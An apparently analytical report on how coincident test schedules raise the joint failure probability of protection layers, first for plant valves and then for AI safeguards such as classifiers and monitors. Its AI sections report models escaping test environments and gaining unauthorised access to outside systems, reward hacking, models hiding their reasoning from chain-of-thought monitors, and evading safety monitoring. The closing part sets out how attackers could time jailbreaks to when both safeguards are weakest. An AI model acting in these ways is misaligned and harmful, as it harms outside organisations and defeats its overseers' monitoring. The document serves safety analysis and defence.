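| Mid-February | 1.3 in 10,000 | 1.75% | 2.3 in a million |
| Mid-May | 4.3 in 10,000 | 0.25% | 1.1 in a million |
| Mid-August | 7.7 in 10,000 | 0.75% | 5.7 in a million |
| Mid-November | 11.5 in 10,000 | 1.25% | 14.4 in a million |
| Average | 6.2 in 10,000 | 1.00% | 5.9 in a million |

Four dates are enough to get within 3% of the exact figure of 6.0 in a million. Multiplying the two averages gives 6.2 in a million, which is slightly too high in this case. The guideline's factor of 1.33 would raise it to 8.3 in a million, more than a third above the exact figure, because the tests don't coincide. If the crew moved the single valve's test to 1 January, the exact figure would be 8.5 in a million and the guideline's factor would give a result only 2% too low.

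The monthly or quarterly values also show when the plant's risk is highest. In this example, the risk in mid-November is more than twice the yearly average, which no correction factor would show.

Fault-tree programs can produce this error, depending on what the analyst enters. In a fault tree, an AND gate represents an event that requires all its inputs, such as the failure of both layers. The program multiplies the input probabilities, which is correct for independent components at any given moment. But if the analyst enters the average, λτ/2, for each component, the program has no information about time. For the two example valves, it multiplies 0.01 by 0.01 and gives 1 in 10,000, whether the crew tests them on the same day or six months apart. Checking the tree's logic will not reveal the error, because the logic is correct.

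A time-dependent fault tree keeps the same gates but gives each component its sawtooth curve. The program evaluates the whole tree at many moments and averages only the top event's probability. This also correctly handles a component shared by both layers, such as a sensor. Multiplying the layers' probabilities, even at a single moment, would count the sensor's failure as two independent events.

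Petri nets are diagrams of the states a system can be in and the events that move it between them. Analysts usually run them as simulations. For the two valves, the computer would draw random failure times, apply the tests and repairs on their actual dates, and record how long both valves were down together. This combines the valves' downtime before averaging, because the computer counts joint downtime directly. A simulation can also include a late test or a month's wait for spare parts, which would be awkward to express in a formula. But it needs many runs because joint failures are rare. The two example valves fail together once in 2,500 years, so estimating their joint downtime to within about 10% takes several hundred thousand simulated years.

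## When the correction changes a safety decision

When two layers are tested on the same dates, their joint downtime is a third longer than an engineer would calculate by multiplying their average failure probabilities. Failure rates are rarely known to within a third, so the engineer may wonder whether the correction is worth making.

### An error of a third in uncertain data

The 61508 Association puts the spread in failure rates at up to a factor of three either way. Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French technical reference work, warns of differences of more than a factor of ten between databases. If the failure rates of two layers each have a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of their estimates, and the errors are independent, the 90% range for their product is a factor of 4.7 either way, which makes a correction of 1.33 look small.

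It still shifts the odds. Suppose the product of averages puts a plant exactly at its risk target, so that with this much uncertainty there seems to be an even chance that the true risk is below the target. If the tests coincide, the chance is really about 38%. With three layers it is 27%, and with four it is 19%. (These figures assume that the errors follow a lognormal distribution, the usual choice for failure rates.)

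Coincident testing always makes the product too low, whereas random errors in the failure rates can go either way. This difference matters most when a company adds up many estimates. On a site with a hundred similar accident scenarios, independent errors in the rates would largely cancel, leaving the total uncertain by about 12%. The timing error would still be 33%, because it affects every term in the same direction. But the random errors cancel only if they are independent. If all the rates come from one database that is wrong, the total will be wrong too.

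Uncertainty that both layers share also makes the product too low. Suppose the two valves are the same model, and its average failure probability is equally likely to be 0.005 or 0.015. The best estimate for each valve is 0.01, so the product is 1 in 10,000. But the expected joint probability is the average of 0.25 and 2.25 in 10,000, which is 1.25 in 10,000. The calculation is the same as for the two halves of the year, except that the failure rate is unknown instead of the date. Testing both valves at the same time raises the figure to 1.67 in 10,000. The correction is therefore still needed when failure data are poor.

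A better defence of the plain product is that the data may already overstate failure rates. The 61508 Association says industrial databases tend to be conservative because they often include more than random hardware failures. For two layers, the timing error is cancelled if both failure rates are 15% too high. For three layers, the rates would have to be 26% too high, and for five layers, 40%.

According to Kenexis, a consultancy, IEC 61508 also refers to a 70% confidence limit for failure rates, a value the analyst is 70% confident the true rate does not exceed. With ten recorded failures, the limit is about 25% above the best estimate, a margin that more than covers the timing error for two layers. With 68 failures, the number in Goff's estimate for riser valves, the margin is only about 7%. A plant with better data therefore has less margin to cover the same timing error. The margin is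 also meant for uncertainty in the data, and using it to absorb a known mistake leaves less for that purpose.

### A plant at its risk target

Suppose an initiating event occurs 0.1 times a year and two protection layers each have an average failure probability of 0.01. Multiplying these gives 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 accident in 100,000 years. If the company's target is no more than 1 accident in 100,000 years, the plant just meets it. But if both layers are tested at the same time, the correct figure is 1.33 accidents in 100,000 years, which exceeds the target.

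With a limit of 1 in 100,000, the correction changes the decision only if the product of averages is between 0.75 and 1 in 100,000, where the plant passes without the correction and fails with it. Adding a third layer with the same average reduces the product to 1 in 10 million a year, but the correct figure is 2 in 10 million. The plant would easily meet the old limit, but it would miss a target of 1 in 10 million by a factor of two.

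| Layers | Yearly frequency from the product | Corrected frequency | Verdict changes if the product is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.33 in 100,000 | 75–100% of the target |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million | 2 in 10 million | 50–100% of the target |
| 4 | 1 in a billion | 3.2 in a billion | 31–100% of the target |

The number of real decisions in these ranges depends on how close plants are to their targets. If estimates were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from a tenth of the target to the target, the correction would reverse 12% of approvals for two layers and 30% for three.

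Designs can also end up near the limit because designers often work backwards from the target to find the weakest layer that meets it. In the example, given the event frequency and the first layer, the second layer must reduce risk by a factor of 100, so it needs an average failure probability of 0.01. A design that meets this requirement exactly leaves no margin for the timing error. With coincident tests, the second layer would need an average of 0.0075, a risk reduction factor of 133.

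A plant rarely needs new equipment to close a gap of this size. Moving one valve's test by three months lowers the accident frequency to 0.96 in 100,000, and moving it by six months lowers it to 0.83. If both valves must be tested at the same time, testing them every ten months lowers it to 0.93.

Someone who would reject an analysis showing a risk of 1.33 in 100,000 against a target of 1 in 100,000 should not treat a 33% error as negligible, because the risk is the same when the calculation understates it.

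All these figures assume that the layers have no common cause of failure. If 1% of each layer's failures also disabled the other layer, shared failures would add another 1 in 100,000 a year. The plant would then miss its target by a factor of two, even without the correction for test dates.

### Timing error and shared failures compared

For two layers with the same average failure probability m = λτ/2 and coincident tests, the joint unavailability is approximately

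m² + m²/3 + βm.

The first term is the product of the averages, the second is the timing error, and the third is the contribution of failures shared between the layers. The second and third terms are equal when

β = m/3 = λτ/6.

Shared failures matter more than the timing error if β is above 0.33% for layers with an average failure probability of 0.01. For layers averaging 0.1, the threshold is 3.3%, or 3.1% with the exact exponential curve.

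The threshold falls as the layers become more reliable. If β stays the same, making both layers ten times as reliable reduces the timing error by a factor of 100 but shared failures by only a factor of 10. An engineer with two strong layers should therefore look for shared causes first. The timing error matters more for weak layers, provided their weakness comes from hidden failures that build up between tests.

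This comparison weakens the argument that the correction matters more with more layers. The correction factor grows from 1.33 for two layers to 2 for three, but it applies to a much smaller number. For three layers, the timing error is m³, which equals the contribution of failures that disable all three when β = m². That value of β is only 0.01% for layers with an average failure probability of 0.01, and 1% for layers with an average of 0.1.

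### Estimates of β between layers

Most published values of β are for similar components, often within one system. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. They suggested β values of 11% to 20%, depending on the type of equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in the 2013 PDS data handbook. For shutdown valves, common-cause events accounted for 68 of the 279 hidden failures, and the suggested β was 12%.

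These values may still be relevant to separate layers, because Hauge and colleagues counted simultaneous failures of similar valves even when the valves served different safety functions. If two layers use the same type of valve and the same crew maintains them, the value could plausibly be as high as 12%. That would add 12 in 10,000 to the joint unavailability of two layers that each have an average failure probability of 0.01, which is 36 times the timing error.

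The best figure for common-cause failures across different systems comes from nuclear power. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *ICDE Topical Report* (2022) examined about 1,800 events from an international database of common-cause failures, including many in which components were only impaired. In 162 of them, all the components in a redundant group failed completely. Three of these also involved another system, which the agency converts into an "intersystem β-factor" of about 0.02.

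That 2% is a share of complete common-cause failures, while β in the formula above is a share of all of a layer's failures. If 5% to 20% of component failures disable a whole redundant group, and 2% of those group failures also disable another system, β between the systems is roughly 0.1% to 0.4%. For layers with an average failure probability of 0.01, the threshold of 0.33% is within this range, so neither effect is clearly larger.

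The 2% is based on only three events, so the true figure could plausibly be anything from 0.4% to 5%. The analysts may also have missed some events, because the database had no standard way to mark those that affected several systems and the search relied partly on keywords. The agency classified one of the three events as only a potential case of dependence between systems.

The individual cases show why different equipment does not guarantee independence. In one, a school of fish blocked the water intakes and clogged the heat exchangers of emergency diesel generators. In another, a faulty modification to one system's start logic stopped another system's pumps from starting, because the two systems shared an electrical cubicle. Less severe events involved the same type of circuit breaker in several systems, or incompatible greases in the pump bearings of two systems. Staggered tests might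 have found the grease problem sooner, but they could not have prevented the blocked intakes.

Collecting more data may take years. Chatri, Azhar and colleagues reported in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (July 2026) that only nine of the 2,197 events in the same database involved different types of component. They expect such events to have a large effect on calculated risk, but for now use them only for qualitative lessons.

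Some sharing between layers is visible in the design. *Optimal SIL Allocation to the Safety Functions Implemented over Layers of Protection* (Alijagic, 2025) describes two layers against gas leaks and fires, each of which reduces risk by a factor of about 100. Both use the same safety computer, which has an average failure probability of 0.0001. The computer alone adds 0.0001 to the joint unavailability, three times the timing error. Alijagic gets a β of about 0.5% by dividing the computer's failure probability by the combined failure probability of both layers. Dividing by the failure probability of one layer would give about 1%.

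Groot (2025), in *Simplified PFD formulae for complex architectures*, complains that engineers pay too much attention to software tools and too little to the definition of β. The accuracy of his own shortcut depends on that definition. For two valves in series, he keeps only the shared failures and drops the whole independent term, including the factor of 4/3. With his example values, an average failure probability of 0.0057 and a β of 5%, the result is only 13% too low. If β were 0.2%, as it might be between different systems, the result would be about 80% too low.

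| Average failure probability of each layer | Timing error | Shared failures, β = 0.2% | Shared failures, β = 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 120 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.33 in 10,000 | 0.2 in 10,000 | 12 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.0033 in 10,000 | 0.02 in 10,000 | 1.2 in 10,000 |

Plants don't always have to estimate β between layers. The American standard ISA 84, as quoted in Creef's *Diversity and Independence with Regard to BPCS and SIS Systems*, requires the likelihood of dependent failures between layers to be "sufficiently low" compared with the layers' safety requirements. The assessment may be qualitative. Creef, who works for a supplier of safety systems, argues that users should be very sceptical of their own subjective estimates. An analyst who has only a qualitative assessment can't tell whether β is above or below 0.33%, and so can't dismiss the timing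 error as smaller than the effect of shared failures.

### Choosing the calculation

An analyst can usually decide in a few minutes how much work the timing error deserves:

1. Multiply the averages and add the shared failures. If the total misses the target, look for the largest contribution and reduce that first.
2. If the total meets the target, multiply the independent part by the factor for coincident tests: 1.33 for two single-component layers or 2 for three. Use a higher factor if the layers have redundant or ageing parts, and leave out layers whose failure probability is constant. If the total still meets the target, ignore the timing error.
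3. If only the factor makes the plant fail, check the actual test dates. For equal intervals and complete tests, use the factor for those dates, or change the dates and recalculate.
4. Build a time-dependent model if no simple factor fits, for example because the layers share components, the tests are incomplete or demands come mostly at one time of year.

The factor for coincident tests is too low when most demands come just before the tests, so a plant with this demand pattern needs the time-dependent model even if it passes the second step.

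Suppose two layers each have an average failure probability of 0.0085, the initiating event again occurs 0.1 times a year and β between the layers is 0.2%. Multiplying the averages gives 0.72 in 100,000 a year from independent failures. Shared failures add 0.17, so the total of 0.89 meets a target of 1 in 100,000. But if the plant tests both layers on the same day, the independent part must be multiplied by 1.33, which raises the total to 1.13 and misses the target. Moving one test by three months reduces both contributions and brings the total down to 0.80.

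Detailed models take more time, so it makes sense to keep them for difficult cases. *Analysis of a Complex Protection Scheme with Component Sharing between Protection Layers* recommends them for scenarios that a layer-of-protection analysis has trouble bringing within the target. Its example is a batch reactor whose control and safety systems share instruments. A fault tree represents the shared parts, common causes and tests together, and the analyst can use it to find test intervals that meet the target at a low maintenance cost.

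## When AI safeguards are re-evaluated and how they weaken in between

An engineer needs the failure rates and test dates of two valves to calculate their joint unavailability. Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, describe their safeguards as layers. To apply the same calculation to these layers, an analyst would need to know when the developer tests each one and how quickly it becomes less reliable between tests. The main safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, describe the layers in detail and the timing in part, but give no failure rates.

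### The layers around a deployed model

Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, still publishes a plan from October 2024 for four layers against misuse. Access controls determine who may use a model and with which safeguards. Real-time classifiers, which are separate machine-learning models, check each request, and check each answer while the main model is writing it. A slower monitoring system then examines the answers more thoroughly. In the fourth layer, when staff discover a new jailbreak (an input that gets a model past its safeguards), they retrain the classifiers and test them against it.

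Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, keeps the access controls and commits the company to classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it deployed. It also lists red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding a way past them.

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, covers similar topics. It separates safeguards against malicious users from safeguards against a model that causes harm on its own. The table groups the framework's main examples.

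| Layer | What it does | Tests that OpenAI suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline dangerous tasks | Red-teaming, measured by success for a given effort; jailbreak bounties and benchmarks |
| Classifiers and monitoring of use | Flag or block harmful requests and answers, and pass some to human reviewers | Share of harmful activity detected; share of flags that are correct; time to patch a known jailbreak |
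| Account controls | Verify identities, ban offenders and limit risky capabilities to trusted users | Red-teamers' success in opening accounts without detection |
| Oversight and containment of agents | Restrict internet access and permissions; have a second model or a person check actions | Red-teamers posing as a harmful agent; attempts to bypass the containment |

For each safeguard, OpenAI chooses a measure of how well it works and sets a minimum result. Before 2025, it reran its capability tests on the model with the safeguards switched on, an approach it now calls flawed. Testing the whole system this way still measures joint failure directly, though crudely. Separate tests give more information about each layer, but someone then has to combine the results.

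A shutdown valve may go years without a demand, whereas a classifier checks every request, so ordinary traffic tests it to some extent. But if a harmful request gets through, nobody may know unless another layer catches it. A classifier's failure is also usually partial, since one that misses one kind of attack may still block the rest, whereas a stuck valve stops nothing. The nearest equivalent of a valve's failure probability is therefore the share of harmful requests that a layer lets through, which depends on what attackers try.

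The layers also help maintain each other. Under Anthropic's 2024 plan, staff regularly update the classifiers with data from the monitoring system, incident response, the bug bounty and red-teaming. Monitoring can therefore reveal a classifier's failure before the next scheduled test, much as built-in diagnostics do in a safety system. But an attack that monitoring misses may never reach the classifier's training data unless a red-teamer or bounty hunter also finds it.

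Anthropic exempts certain trusted users from the classifiers, for example for safety testing, and its 2024 plan describes the vetting of such partners as a "compensating control". If the vetting clears someone it should have rejected, the classifiers will not block that person's misuse.

### What sets the date of a re-evaluation

OpenAI's framework ties most re-evaluations to events. It applies to any new or changed deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already addresses the risks at that threshold. A model reaches the High threshold if it could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it could create an unprecedented kind of threat. Before OpenAI releases a frontier model, it runs automated capability tests. If the model reaches High, staff compile the evidence on its safeguards in a single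 report, and an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient.

A frontier release therefore always leads to capability tests but not always to new safeguard tests. OpenAI expects that most deployments may "need few new safeguards and associated stress-testing" beyond what earlier deployments have. Reuse saves work, but a weakness in a reused safeguard affects every model that relies on it.

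Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models, describing their state on a date no more than 30 days before publication. For each model, the report must list the safeguards and discuss how effective they are. The policy doesn't specify how recent the evidence of effectiveness must be, so a report published on time could rely on an old test. Anthropic also publishes an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

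The safeguards may change between Risk Reports. Anthropic commits either to keep its practices as described or to report noteworthy deviations, generally in a later Risk Report. Outsiders might therefore learn of a temporary gap only months after it has closed. The policy also provides for an outside review about once a year, but it checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the safeguards worked.

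An earlier version of the policy required Anthropic to repeat capability tests every three months. In 2024, Anthropic finished one round three days late. It reported that the extra days had improved the quality of the tests, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Plant operators face the same choice between testing often and testing thoroughly.

Legal duties add further dates for review. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it intends to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI updates its report on a model if it has reason to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or further training that changes the model's capabilities. In any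 case, it decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models.

| Document | What prompts the re-evaluation | Interval | What is re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, Risk Report | The calendar | 3–6 months | Capabilities, behaviour and safeguards; no interval for retesting safeguards |
| Anthropic's policy, additional analysis | A significantly more capable or riskier model | None; within 30 days for internal models | The risks of that model |
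| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A deployment that could reach a threshold not yet covered | None | Capabilities; new safeguard tests only where needed |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Evidence that safeguards are not working as expected | None | Whether the safeguards are sufficient |
| OpenAI's governance framework, EU models | Reason to think the risks are no longer acceptable | None | The model's risks, including the effectiveness of safeguards |
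| OpenAI's governance framework, EU models | The calendar | 6 months | Whether the report needs an update; no new test required |
| OpenAI's governance framework, California and EU | The calendar | 12 months | The framework document itself |

None of these rules sets a test interval τ for an individual safeguard. OpenAI can also skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code. An unchanged model may still have become easier to misuse because attackers have learned more about it. The rule on serious incidents and other new evidence should cover that case, but only once someone has noticed. Such triggers can't reveal a hidden failure, which produces no event to respond to.

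Developers may test their safeguards far more often than these documents require. Anthropic describes its red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence as continual, and OpenAI replaced its safety drills with continuous red-teaming in 2025. One of Anthropic's goals is internal red-teaming that finds jailbreaks better than all its bug bounty participants combined. That goal is part of a roadmap, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the roadmap's goals are not hard commitments. Continuous testing would shorten the time a failure stays hidden, but the size of the reduction depends on the share of possible attacks that testers cover, and neither policy gives a figure for that share.

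### Why an unchanged safeguard can weaken

Unlike a valve, which can corrode or seize, an unmodified classifier will give the same answer to the same input next year as it does today, so it weakens only if something around it changes.

Attackers are one source of change, and Anthropic's policy says the company can't guarantee that it will keep meeting its standard for preventing misuse, given "continually adaptive attackers". Finding a jailbreak is a sudden event, like a valve seizing, and the probability that either has happened rises with the time since the last successful check. A sawtooth could therefore be a reasonable model for this part of the risk. To build that model, an analyst would need to know how often attackers find new jailbreaks and how long the developer takes to patch them. OpenAI's framework suggests measuring the time to patch and the prevalence of jailbreaks in past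 deployments, but contains no results.

Users also learn to get more out of an unchanged model. OpenAI treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what people may later achieve with the model. Safeguards adequate for the capabilities measured at release may therefore be inadequate a few months later.

A stronger model can make existing safeguards inadequate much faster, because it changes what they have to withstand. When OpenAI issued its framework in April 2025, it had no model at the Critical threshold and expected to revise the framework before it had one. The framework requires the company to halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that tests over the previous few days had shown significant advances in Astra,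 a model still in development. These tests and expert assessments led the company to conclude on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity.

Monitors can look for signs of harmful intent in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the chain of thought. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. The post does not give the size of the fraction or a measurement of the effect. If the training did have this effect, a monitor that depends on the chain of thought would have become less reliable even though nobody had changed it.

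OpenAI's governance framework describes the same problem arising as models improve. In the second of its three tiers for loss of control, a model can evade monitoring of its chain of thought. In the third, monitoring can't reliably show whether the model is evading human control. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, so they are better read as expected difficulties than as measurements.

### Faults that earlier checks had missed

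Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of Claude's hacking ability in environments that should have had no internet connection, but an outside partner's environment did have one. In three incidents, Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The earliest incidents date from April, and Anthropic identified all three on 24 July 2026, so the fault went unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had detected the intrusion.

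Anthropic found the incidents in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. Before that review, it had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of the records. A random tenth of the runs would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six, and the automated review would still have had to recognise the problem. Anthropic began the full review, which was unscheduled, after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped from a test environment.

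These incidents are weak evidence for a sawtooth. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with its partner, so the fault was probably there from the first run, like the fire detector in the wrong place. The probability that the containment was down would then have been constant. The number of runs grew over the weeks, and with it the chance that one of them would do damage.

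A backlog in another of Anthropic's checks does resemble a rising failure probability. Anthropic trains its models partly in reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks that reward success. Some have flaws that let a model collect the reward without doing the work, which is called reward hacking. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than reviewers could vet them, and flawed ones were arriving faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April it froze all changes for about a month and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks.

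That 10% describes the material that the review had let through, so it can't be used as the review's failure probability. Anthropic also doesn't report how the share changed over time, which would show how steeply it rose. The tests were also imperfect, since human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms and the automated checks had missed some flawed environments.

Anthropic's pre-release tests of its models also have limited coverage. In a later assessment of the July incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The company has since added tests that target the behaviour directly, including a deliberately misconfigured task with no permitted solution. These tests improve coverage of a failure that has already occurred, but Anthropic still describes the most worrying behaviour as challenging to detect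 before release.

### Suspended tests and simultaneous updates

Anthropic began its review on 23 July 2026 and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It soon resumed the internal ones. It had resumed the external ones by 31 August, though its post does not give the date. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some still needed manual review at the end of August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that OpenAI had also paused some model work over safety concerns.

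The suspended evaluations measured what the models could do without the classifiers and monitoring that protect public versions. Anthropic's two posts do not indicate that it stopped testing those safeguards, so the break in testing is not evidence that they went unchecked. Any effect of the break on the safeguards would have been indirect, because developers use capability results to decide how strong safeguards need to be.

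The evaluations are more useful as an example of a test that takes layers of protection out of service, as testing a valve on a running pipeline does. With the classifiers off, Anthropic relied largely on the configuration of the test environment, which it describes as a single layer where several were necessary. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, but it does not describe testing this. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, again without cyber safeguards, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

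During the pause, Anthropic changed several layers at once. It built a classifier that detects attempts to escape from a test environment, blocks the action and alerts a person. It moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation and ran automated monitors over the records of recent tests. The monitors found misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a compromise of outside systems. For the training environments, Anthropic built a similar classifier, modified so that models would not learn to evade it. The two classifiers may share blind spots because their designs are similar, but the post contains no evidence either way.

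OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a comparable response on 18 August. Its models' intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the early results on Astra had made its work on monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent. OpenAI's disclosure of the intrusion had already prompted Anthropic's review, so the same incident led two competing companies to re-examine several kinds of safeguard that summer.

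Fixed reporting dates also bring assessments together. OpenAI compiles the evidence on all of a deployment's safeguards in one report, and Anthropic describes its safeguards as they stand on a single date. The tests may have been run at different times, so a shared report date does not mean the safeguards were tested at the same time. Only the test dates would show how closely the safeguards follow a common schedule, which matters for estimating the probability that they fail together.

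A flaw in training can also damage several layers at once, weakening a model's refusals and leading it to work against its containment and monitoring. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that were open to reward hacking, then placed it in simulated scenarios. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack outside systems. It was also willing to give advice on building biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Anthropic also ran the cybersecurity scenarios on the original model and several of its public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree.

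The experiment shows that a common cause is possible, but not how often one arises in practice, because Anthropic selected the 80 environments for their flaws. Ordinary training mixes such environments with sound ones, and reviewers remove many of the flawed ones. Staggering the tests of refusals, monitoring and containment would not prevent a common cause, though it might reveal one sooner.

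## Joint failure of AI safeguards on a shared schedule

The table pairs each term in the valve calculation with its nearest equivalent for an AI safeguard, such as a classifier or a monitor.

| Term | Shutdown valve | AI safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden failure | The valve has seized and nobody knows | An attack or a model can get past the safeguard and the developer doesn't know |
| Proof test | The crew closes the valve and times it | Red-teamers or automated evaluations attack the version in use |
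| Repair | The crew frees or replaces the valve | Staff retrain the classifier, change the monitor or tighten access |
| Demand | An emergency that requires the valve to close | A harmful request, or an unauthorised action by the model |
| Test interval | Time between two proof tests | Time between two thorough evaluations of the same safeguard |

Software testers already recognise the first entry. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes systems that pass their tests and later degrade. A model's provider may release a new version, or the documents the system uses may change, and the product then behaves differently even though its own code has not changed.

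### What existing models cover

Most published work on joint failure covers AI safeguards at a single moment. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the optimistic calculation: if ten safety techniques each fail with probability 0.1, and the failures are independent, all ten fail together with a probability of 1 in 10 billion. The paper focuses on the possibility that the techniques share causes of failure. Test timing can also make the product wrong. If each 0.1 is the average of a sawtooth and the developer re-evaluates all ten techniques on the same day, the true average probability of joint failure is about 93 times higher, by the ratio 2ⁿ/(n + 1) with n = 10.

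Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the beta factor to AI systems that audit other AI systems. An auditor built on the same model family, tools or guardrails as the system it checks tends to miss the same faults. If the shared parts cause both to miss a fault with probability γ, adding more auditors with the same parts cannot bring the chance of an undetected fault below γ. *SAGE* (2026) derives the same limit for layers of guardrails. For an auditor from the same model family, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90% of the misses are shared. They chose this value without measuring it, and it is more than four times the highest β that Hauge and colleagues suggested for oil and gas equipment.

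Safeguards may also fail together because some kinds of harmful behaviour are easier to get out of the underlying model than others. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examined several jailbreak defences around one language model and attributed 71% of the association between their failures to how hard it was to get each kind of behaviour out of the undefended model. This resembles Eckhardt and Lee's account of software, in which separately written programs fail on the same difficult inputs. Changing the evaluation dates would not reduce this dependence.

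Some work on related problems does account for time. *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (2025) calculates the probability that a connected vehicle suffers both a functional failure and a successful cyberattack, and shows that releasing a patch earlier lowers it. The closest comparison is *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), in which Nagaraj and Lee, two economists at the US Federal Reserve System, compare synchronous, staggered and random schedules for monitors that watch a fleet of AI agents. Their schedules set when the monitors look at the agents, whereas a proof-test schedule sets when somebody checks the monitors. Applying the proof-test formulas to AI safeguards is therefore an extrapolation from industrial plants.

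### Two safeguards with a 90-day interval

Suppose a developer re-evaluates a classifier and a monitor every 90 days, and each has λτ = 0.2. Each safeguard then develops a hidden failure about once in 450 days and has an average failure probability of 0.1. The numbers in this example and the other AI examples below are invented.

| Calculation | Joint failure probability | Days per year with both down |
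|---|---|---|
| Product of the averages | 1.00% | 3.7 |
| Both evaluated on the same day | 1.33% | 4.9 |
| Evaluations 45 days apart | 0.83% | 3.0 |

A λτ of 0.2 is twice the usual limit for the straight-line approximation. The exact curve gives 0.88% for the product of the averages and 1.15% for a shared test date, which lowers the ratio only slightly, from 1.33 to 1.31.

A classifier usually fails against some kinds of attack and not others, so the calculation applies to one kind at a time. Against that kind, the classifier either works or doesn't until staff retrain it.

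Shared causes could raise the probability of joint failure far more than the shared date does, which raises it only from 1% to 1.33%. If the classifier and the monitor shared 90% of their failures, both would be down at the same time about 9% of the time. A developer who runs both on the same underlying model should probably look for shared failures before changing any dates.

### Safeguards that are weakest after an update

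A valve is most reliable just after a test, but an AI safeguard may be least reliable then if the evaluation leads to an update that introduces new faults. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that a defence that works at deployment may degrade after a model update.

Suppose each safeguard fails with probability 0.5 for the first 5% of the interval, or four and a half days, until staff correct the update. For the rest of the interval, it fails with probability 0.02. The average is

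0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.044,

and the product of two such averages is 0.19%. If both updates happen on the same day, the joint failure probability is

0.05 × 0.5² + 0.95 × 0.02² = 0.0129,

or 1.29%, which is 6.7 times the product. If the weak periods don't overlap, it is

0.10 × 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.02² = 0.0014,

or 0.14%, slightly below the product.

The maximum factor of 4/3 applies only to sawtooth curves. Here the standard deviation of each safeguard's failure probability is 2.4 times its mean, compared with 0.58 times for a sawtooth, so the formula 1 + ρ·c₁·c₂ gives a factor of 6.7. If the safeguards never failed outside the weak period, the factor would rise to the length of the interval divided by the length of the weak period, which is 20 when the weak period is 5% of the interval and 100 when it is 1%.

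When the updates coincide, 97% of the joint failure probability falls within the first four and a half days. The developer can avoid nearly all of it by updating one safeguard five days after the other. With the sawtooth, most of the benefit required a gap of a quarter of the interval, or about three weeks here.

Nobody has published the curve for a real safeguard, so it isn't clear which of the two examples is more realistic. A safeguard could also follow both patterns, with a weak period after each update and then a slow rise in failure probability as attackers learn.

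### Attackers who choose the moment

The averages apply only if harmful requests arrive at random times. An attacker who knows the schedule can wait until both safeguards are most likely to be down. In the sawtooth example, the chance that both are down just before an evaluation is 4% with a shared date and 2% with evaluations 45 days apart. In the update example, an attacker who strikes right after an update has a 25% chance of getting past both safeguards if they were updated together and a 1% chance if they were not. Developers announce new models, so an attacker may be able to guess when the safeguards changed without inside information.

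Evaluating the safeguards on separate dates helps less against an attacker who keeps trying. In the sawtooth example, both safeguards fail together about once in six years on average, whether or not the evaluations coincide. Someone who tries every day will find nearly all of the periods when both have failed. An attacker may also discover a way past the classifier, keep it secret, and wait to use it until the monitor is weak.

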